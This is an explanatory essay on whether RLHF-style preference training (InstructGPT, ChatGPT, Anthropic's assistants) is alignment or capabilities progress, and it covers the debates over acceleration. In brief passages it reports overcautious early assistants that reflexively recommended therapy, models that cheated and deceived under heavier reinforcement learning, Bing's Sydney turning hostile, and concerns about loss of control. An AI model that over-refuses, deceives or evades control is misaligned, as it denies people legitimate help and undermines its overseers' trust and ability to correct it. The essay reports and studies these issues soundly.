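# Is making models helpful and instruction-following alignment progress or capabilities progress?

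## InstructGPT: how it was trained and why OpenAI called it alignment

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained on human judgments to follow instructions. OpenAI presented the work as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people want. People who work on AI safety have disagreed ever since about whether this kind of training makes AI safer or mostly makes it more capable.

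### Pretraining and the three steps

GPT-3 began, as large language models do, with pretraining: the model works through a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. What comes out of pretraining is a system that continues text, and a continuation isn't always an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example in French. Asked for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which is a fair guess at what might follow such a line on a web page of writing exercises. InstructGPT got the same prompt and started telling the story. (The researchers chose the prompt to make the point,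 though they did not choose among the outputs.)

To change GPT-3's behaviour, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, and trained the model further in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. The labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those answers in much the same way as it had on web pages. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website. The labelers had to write the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers seldom phrased requests as instructions.

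For the second step the labelers ranked answers instead of writing them. They saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and put them in order, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network of 6 billion parameters that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

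loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model in effect gives a 73% chance that a labeler would choose that answer, and the loss is 0.31. If it has the two answers the wrong way round by 1 point, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Only the gap matters: adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

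The third step was reinforcement learning, which is where the method gets its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF. (People often use the name for all three steps together.) The model answered some 31,000 different prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No person judged anything at this stage. The catch is that the reward model only approximates the labelers, and a model that trains hard enough against an approximation will find answers that score well and that nobody would like. So OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of step one:

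reward = r − β log(π_RL / π_SFT)

Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, π_SFT is the probability that the step-one model assigns to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used β = 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times as probable loses about 0.09 points. In the final version, the researchers also mixed in some ordinary next-token training to limit what they call an alignment tax, a loss of performance on standard benchmarks.

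Researchers developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train models that summarise text. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to more or less any request a customer might type.

### What OpenAI found

Labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that margin arose because nothing in GPT-3's prompt indicated that it should act as an assistant, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had about the same preferences.

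The results on truthfulness are more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common falsehoods, the preprint's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues left that figure out of the introduction to the version published at the NeurIPS conference, where the results section describes the gains as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

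InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it had no advantage without that request. It also showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

### OpenAI's case for calling it alignment

Ouyang and colleagues call the language-modelling objective used in pretraining "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On this view, GPT-3's useless answers and its toxic ones have the same source, and a bigger model will not necessarily be better at following a user's intent, because size only improves its performance on the wrong objective.

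The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) The low cost matters for safety because developers are likely to skip an expensive safety method. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI also argued that training with less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining can't teach a model much that is new. It suggested that one way to think of this training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but users had trouble getting at.

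OpenAI's last argument is that training models for paying customers helps alignment research, because researchers quickly learn which techniques work. Earlier alignment work was largely theoretical, or confined to toy problems and academic datasets. The InstructGPT researchers concede that this approach does not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. But they reply that several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a building block, so it is worth testing how well RLHF works.

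If a mismatch between pretraining and the user's purpose is misalignment, as the first argument holds, then fine-tuning for any purpose seems to count as alignment, and companies had been fine-tuning models on human data for years. The researchers respond in a footnote that such fine-tuning usually aims at good performance on a company's own use case, whereas they aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That difference is one of intent, and a sceptic can reply that the trained model is the same either way. Similar training methods also already existed. FLAN and T0, two projects from the year before, had trained models on academic datasets rewritten as instructions, and the FLAN paper's title advertises better "zero-shot" learning, which is a capability. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those datasets for comparison, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the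 time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. So OpenAI's data suited its customers' requests much better, but the kind of training was not obviously different.

Both sides can cite the result about model size. The researchers reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size did. They took this as a reason to spend more on aligning existing models and less on training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. But a company with no interest in safety would have made the same investment, because RLHF was cheap and improved the product more than making the model vastly larger would.

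I think most people would agree that the two readings are compatible once it is clear that the labelers were judging which answer they preferred. The 1.3-billion-parameter model does not know more than the 175-billion-parameter one, and nothing in the comparison suggests that it reasons better. RLHF probably added little to the model's capabilities if that means what it could do under ideal prompting, but it added a great deal if that means what an ordinary user can get out of it. The second sense is the one that matters commercially, as the launch of ChatGPT later that year showed.

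### Doing what the user wants, and doing what is good

Some of the dispute comes from the word "alignment". Paul Christiano, one of the InstructGPT paper's primary authors, used a narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a statement about motives. An assistant who buys apples for someone, mistakenly believing that they like apples when they prefer oranges, is still aligned. Under this definition, more knowledge or skill makes the assistant better without making it more aligned, and working out what is morally right is a separate problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment.

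By that definition, InstructGPT has a decent claim to count as alignment. It started from the same pretrained network as GPT-3 and differed only in its fine-tuning, so extra knowledge is an unlikely explanation for its better ratings. But the ratings can't show that the model is *trying* to do anything. Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it. The InstructGPT researchers had the same problem with honesty. Measuring it would have meant comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, which they couldn't observe, so they measured truthfulness instead.

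Value alignment further requires that a system act on values that are good for people in general, including people who never gave it an instruction. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Aligning with intentions is better than aligning with instructions, because following instructions literally may lead to absurd results. But people can intend foolish or cruel things. Even aligning with a person's interests is not enough, because a person may benefit from stealing but is not entitled to steal.

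InstructGPT shows how far intent alignment and value alignment can diverge. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that in most cases they follow the user's instruction even when that could lead to harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. As noted earlier, it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect. Together, these results suggest that the model had become better at following instructions, whether they asked for respectful or biased text. That counts as success for intent alignment, but following the instruction to be biased is a failure of value alignment.

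The InstructGPT researchers tried to reconcile helpfulness with truthfulness and harmlessness by counting the latter two among a user's "implicit intentions", but this fails when the user intends harm. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They left training models to refuse some requests to later work, and warned that such models might refuse innocent requests too.

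*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) allows that alignment with instructions and intentions may be an important stepping stone towards alignment with social values. That seems right, since telling a model to respect a rule only works if it follows instructions. But people with harmful aims can equally use a model that follows instructions, and OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT describes greater susceptibility to misuse as a by-product of the training.

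### Whose preferences the model learned

Labelers, not users, ranked the outputs, and they had to guess from each prompt what the user wanted, so even the phrase "what the user wants" is generous. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but usually only one judged each comparison, so most of the data could not show where they would have disagreed. The reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it was trained on with 72% accuracy, about the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, and the choices of other labelers with 70% accuracy.

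Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, not to any broader notion of human values. The prompts were over 96% English. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The training also reflected the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the labelers' guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and of the customers who wrote the prompts. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The paper also says that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

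Critics from outside the technical field think the problem is more basic than a small sample. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, accept that feedback training has improved the performance of language models but deny that it is enough for safety or ethics. They argue that paid raters have a reason to give the answers they think their mostly American or Western employers want, so recruiting raters in more countries may not bring in more values. Values also change, while a trained model keeps the ones that some people held at one time. Many harms depend on where and how people use a system, which a rater cannot judge from one answer seen out of context. Companies then sell the models around the world, which spreads the norms of the places where they are built.

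Most of this is argument rather than measurement. The point about guessing barely applies to InstructGPT, since its labelers had OpenAI's written guidelines. The point about context is harder to answer. OpenAI at first had the labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

People's preferences among models also depend on who is doing the rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. Many of the conversations focused on personal values and controversial subjects. The models' rankings varied by region, with one model gaining seven places among participants in Africa and another losing seven in Asia. In a simulation, random groups of 100 Americans each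 picked one model for everybody. All-white groups chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as the models chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white people worse. No model came close to pleasing everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample was shown next to three others drawn at random, it was a participant's first choice 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

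These numbers need some care because the models differed in many ways besides their values, such as how often they refused to answer, and samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they skewed white, Western and educated, so the study may well understate the disagreement in the world. Perhaps its most useful result here comes from the opening survey, in which people rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the person's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. People come close to agreeing that models should be helpful but are far from agreeing on whether models should reflect their values, which may be part of why helpfulness was the first thing that preference training delivered.

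Researchers have tried several answers. The InstructGPT paper suggested models that different groups could condition on their own preferences, and Kirk and colleagues list later work on models personalised to a single user. Personalisation respects differences between people, but it brings back the problem of users with bad intentions and does nothing for third parties. Other projects look for views that a group can share. One trained a model to write statements that people with opposed views could agree on, and in 2023 the AI company Anthropic had members of the public help draw up the principles for a model. Such principles are the basis of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list and so replaces many of the human raters. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that researchers have borrowed principles from documents such as the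 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Outsiders can read a written list and object to it, but somebody still has to write it. Gabriel had already argued that no technique would remove the question of which principles to choose. He sees the task as finding a fair way to choose them among people who will go on disagreeing.

In 2026, RLHF is one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Other parts include feedback from other models and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, a paper by Kreuter that treats RLHF as a form of survey design, reports that RLHF is still widely credited with turning text predictors into general-purpose systems that people can steer. The paper describes the preferences that developers collect this way as "neither free-form nor pluralistic".

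## ChatGPT: whether human-feedback research sped up AI development

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up. It had trained the model with RLHF, much as it had trained InstructGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest start they knew of for any consumer app. Several of the people who developed RLHF did so to make AI safer, and ChatGPT's success raised the question of whether they had brought dangerous AI closer instead.

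### RLHF before ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on it, uses the example of a system that answers questions. Developers would usually have people write answers and train the system to copy them. A good answer that looks nothing like the human one then counts as a failure, and the system can't learn to do better than the people it copies. Having people rate the system's own answers avoids both problems, but it takes a lot of human work, because the answers change as the system learns and people have to keep rating the new ones. So the essay proposes training a second model to predict the ratings, which is what InstructGPT's reward model does.

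The motive for this research was safety. The essay argues that training methods that involve people more tend to be easier to control, but that developers will pass them over if they cost too much. The expense was also keeping researchers from trying such methods.

Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments and so had little interest in the deeper problems with the approach. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing it first with feedback generated by an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

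The result was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano wrote with Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and others. Software agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. People took about five hours to give 5,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers also taught agents new behaviours, including a backflip, with about an hour of human time. In *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray write that the robot trained on feedback did the backflip more elegantly than one trained on a reward formula they had written by hand.

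Language models took longer. Christiano had hoped to have a version working in the first half of 2018, but an early prototype did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team on the problem in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team began applying it to products under Ryan Lowe, and their work became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, succeeded him.

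### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of this work. He starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system could behave well until it was too late to stop it. But he thinks it is very unclear whether these problems become fatal before or after AI has transformed society. Many of the proposed fixes also involve training on expensive human judgments.

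On that view it made sense to build the basic method first. Few people will worry that RLHF can't fix a speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem, especially when existing models have many ordinary faults. Building it also lets researchers test their ideas about risk, and Christiano thinks the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously. Some earlier alignment research mattered only if learning from people required an impractical number of human judgments, and researchers could choose better problems once they knew it didn't.

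Christiano also values the practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers can get complicated things working in small steps. He thinks a safety community would never learn to do this if it avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful.

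This doesn't mean that all work on RLHF is good. Christiano rejects what he calls a "vague association" between RLHF progress and alignment progress, and says each project needs its own argument for why it addresses an important failure.

Critics argue that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano answers that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thinks imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, works nearly as well, and that cruder tricks can fix many of the obvious problems. He expects RLHF to matter more to companies over time, but thinks they would have developed it by then anyway. He also expects safety research in general to contribute little to capabilities, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up.

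Christiano also doubts that holding back would have helped. If models are worse at doing what people want, the public and investors will underestimate them for longer. Progress slows at first, then speeds up when people notice what the models can do and spending rises quickly from a lower base. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Christiano would rather see the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer already spending heavily has less room for a sudden increase. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. He estimates that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

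These replies are in tension. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, avoiding RLHF would hide very little of what models can do, and the overhang would be small. The replies are better read as alternatives. Either RLHF made little difference to products, or it made a large difference and much of the resulting progress would have come later in a rush without it. The second alternative also depends on what people do with the extra time, since, as one critic pointed out, they could decide not to rush when the gap became clear.

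The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway has a similar problem, because it seems to cancel the benefits of Christiano's work along with the harms. He replies that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that starting early let safety researchers move on to the next problem before RLHF was commercially important. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work did not go well on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only later. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having models debate each other, to give interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have worked on other things until somebody else built RLHF. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact, and it weakens his case for starting early.

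Long after publishing the defence, he added a footnote of numerical estimates that he calls wild guesses. He thinks his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He guesses that he may have sped up progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

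Christiano doesn't think speeding up AI by even a week would have been a major loss, because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening per week in 2018. This assumes that when something like ChatGPT draws public attention to AI sooner, safety work moves forward along with everything else, so the lost week comes from the early years, when little safety work was happening. If safety work instead grows over time regardless of what AI can do, the lost week comes at the end, when many more people are working on the problem.

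### The $10 billion objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano's claim about the bottom line made no sense so soon after ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he called "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also did not think that others were about to do the same. He said that a year and a half had passed between the two releases (it was nearly two and a half years), and that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

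Christiano disputed the premise. The models had improved a good deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT. More important, in his view, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try. ChatGPT went viral because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter added that it was free. Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

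He also thought $10 billion was too much to credit to one product. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and GPT-3 had all affected investment, and crediting each with a similar amount would give a total far larger than the variation to be explained. He later withdrew part of this objection, because independent causes combine by adding their variances. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes with standard deviations of $10 billion each could account for all of it, since 100 × 10² = 100².

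Habryka then showed how he might arrive at the figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of this variation came from how well products did. By these guesses, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

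This cleared up much of the disagreement, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. He accepted that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, if that meant 2% to 5% of the total. An increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

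Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and so would speed it up perhaps three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried about the number of competitors, because Google and Microsoft seemed to him less careful than the existing AGI labs, and regulation would be harder with both of them in the race.

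Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano credited it with much less. Almost every step in these estimates is a guess: the total investment, the share that depends on products, the share of ChatGPT's success owed to RLHF, and above all the conversion of dollars into weeks, for which neither man had data. One commenter thought Habryka's investment totals were far too high and suggested about $50 billion between the major companies. A lower total would make $10 billion a larger share, so the correction doesn't obviously support Christiano's case.

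### Was it the training or the chat window?

The best comparison available at the time was between two models that OpenAI offered to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second, released days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. One user had been unimpressed by 002 in small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

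At most, the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning step. OpenAI warned that it might have trained its models on different data. It also trained 002 partly on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so 002 had learned from human feedback too. The small gap between the two models is therefore weak evidence about whether the whole programme of learning from human ratings sped up AI.

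A month later Habryka found what looked like a better test. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and users soon found that it called itself Sydney and could turn hostile. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product, and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Another commenter supported him on one point, arguing that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when people try to abuse it, which is what a large company worries about.

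Sydney is still a poor experiment. It could search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. It also repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had been trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Microsoft later disclosed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, so its underlying model also differed from ChatGPT's. The company limited conversation length within days and kept the product running, so "unviable" was too strong, even if the episode was embarrassing.

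ChatGPT's makers gave an account that supports both men. Leike told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that the model was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that similar models had been available to developers for almost a year. That fits Christiano's view that the public was catching up with existing technology. But Leike also credited the chat interface and the work of making the model more helpful and closer to what people wanted. It is hard to divide the credit between the interface and the training, because people could hold a good conversation in the chat window only after OpenAI had trained the model for it.

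Habryka was largely right about Google's reaction. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. But it built Bard on LaMDA, which it had shown to the public in 2021 and had been slow to release. Google already had much of the technology, as we would expect from Christiano's overhang argument. It became more willing to risk releasing it, and a competitor's success seems to have contributed more to that change than any new training method did.

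Given later investment figures, Habryka's estimate of a $10 billion effect also now looks plausible, and perhaps low. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was about $25 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. ChatGPT did not cause all of that investment. Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, came in January 2023, but the two companies had been in talks since before ChatGPT's launch.

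Whether others would soon have developed RLHF is harder to settle. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if somebody had warned him, so he wanted examples from teams with no link to Christiano's circle. DeepMind had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but its authors included Irving, who had such a link. The method was attracting wider interest, though. In early 2022 *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks", because a model with about a hundredth of the parameters had matched GPT-3. After that result was published, other companies probably would not have taken many years to copy the method.

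It is likely that ChatGPT sped up AI development by some weeks and that RLHF was responsible for a real but uncertain part of this. Christiano underestimated how much the product would matter. His claim that companies were going to close the gap between what models could do and what the public had seen was better supported.

### How opinion has moved since

Before 2017, Christiano met the objection that human feedback was too expensive. That objection has since been replaced by the opposite one, that companies would obviously train on human feedback anyway and safety researchers should work on what it can't fix. One forum commenter, who was not a researcher, counted this change in objections as progress, since a decade earlier people had worried about how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand.

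The people who did the work have since moved in different directions. Lowe, who had left OpenAI, criticised the company in May 2025 for training a model on users' thumbs-up ratings, which he called risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. He had been nervous in early 2025 because heavier reinforcement learning had produced models that cheated and deceived, but he said fairly simple training had since greatly reduced the problem. He still considers it an unsolved problem to align systems whose work people can't understand. In May 2026, in a post reproduced in traeai's *Jan Leike on X*, he recalled a time when perhaps a dozen people worked on alignment as a side project, and said that RLHF on language models had made it "a lot more practical".

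Christiano has grown more alarmed. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November, he called on AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

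His call for a pause is consistent with his argument about overhang, which was about when to slow down. He thought extra time was of little use in 2018, when there was nothing dangerous to study, and would be far more useful close to the danger, where he now thinks the world is. If powerful AI may be a year away, the difference between Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 is no longer trivial, at least if the time lost comes at the end.

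As early as 2023, Christiano thought that critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He wrote that the bigger argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Irving, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Anthropic argues that others will build frontier models anyway and that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. However, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

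## Benchmarks: whether alignment gains can be separated from capability gains

The dispute over ChatGPT was based largely on guesses about money and timing. Other researchers have tried to measure whether preference training makes models safer or more capable. Some tested one model before and after the training. Others compared many finished models to see whether those with the best safety scores were simply the most capable, but a comparison between models is not evidence of what training does to any one of them.

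### One model, before and after

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell and colleagues considered building such an assistant to be alignment research because it meant trying the whole problem at once. Like OpenAI, they found most earlier work too narrow or too speculative. Language models could attempt almost any task that fits in text, so researchers no longer had a good excuse for not trying to align a general system. They shared the worry that extremely capable AI will be a different kind of problem, but thought that an aligned model at the current level would be the best starting point for studying it. If they kept failing to build one, that would be a persuasive argument for caution about building larger models.

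Their first method was only a prompt. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words long in total, and put them before the user's request. The prompt made small models write worse code but improved the code of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers also wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and admitted that they had not tried to separate alignment from capabilities in these items. Larger models did somewhat better on them even without the prompt.

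RLHF came next, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked with models and chose between two answers at each turn. Some asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic trained reward models on these choices, used those models to train assistants of various sizes, and compared the assistants with the original models on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

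After training on human feedback, small models did worse on benchmarks, the same kind of alignment tax that OpenAI had tried to limit in InstructGPT. But the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they answered without examples, and about as well as before when the prompt included worked examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that large models have essentially no alignment tax, and wrote that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". They added that the small models may have done worse partly because the feedback came from conversations with the largest one.

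Worked examples in a prompt show a model what kind of answer the tester wants. If RLHF raises scores only when the prompt has no such examples, that suggests it mostly made existing abilities easier to use, as with InstructGPT.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives similar results. OpenAI tested the model on 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and its average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The model did better on 13 and worse on 15, with chemistry rising from 58% to 72% and microeconomics falling from 90% to 77%. Many of these changes could be noise. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest with 25 questions, the rise from 20% to 32% was only three more right answers.

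The prompts for these exams included worked examples, which greatly help a model not trained to follow instructions. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was sensible for measuring what GPT-4 knew, but it also removed from the results most of the advantage that RLHF gives an ordinary user.

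The gap between base and post-trained models can be very large on questions that require written answers. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave the base versions of DeepSeek V3 and Ministral 3 14B less than 3% of the maximum score, far below the post-trained versions. The base models answered every question but rarely supplied the analysis it called for. This comparison is much less controlled than OpenAI's, since the prompts and length limits differed and post-training now includes a lot besides RLHF.

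### Where the tax went

Knowledge tests don't measure the tradeoff that Bai and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, the most helpful answer to somebody planning a bank robbery is also harmful. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa.

Some early assistants learned harmlessness too well and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request because the crowdworkers who provoked the models always picked the worse answer. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

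Crowdworkers found assistants trained only for helpfulness more helpful than assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the purely helpful ones were far easier to provoke into harmful behavior. The two goals conflicted less in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%.

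Whether alignment makes a model less useful to the user depends on which part of alignment one means. Harmlessness is the part that does, at least some of the time, and it is also closer to what most people mean by safety.

### Many models compared

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wanted safety researchers to show that their work did more than make models smarter. They point out that a smarter model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it. A method that improves a safety score by improving the model in general therefore has an unclear effect on overall safety. They call the general improvement a capabilities externality.

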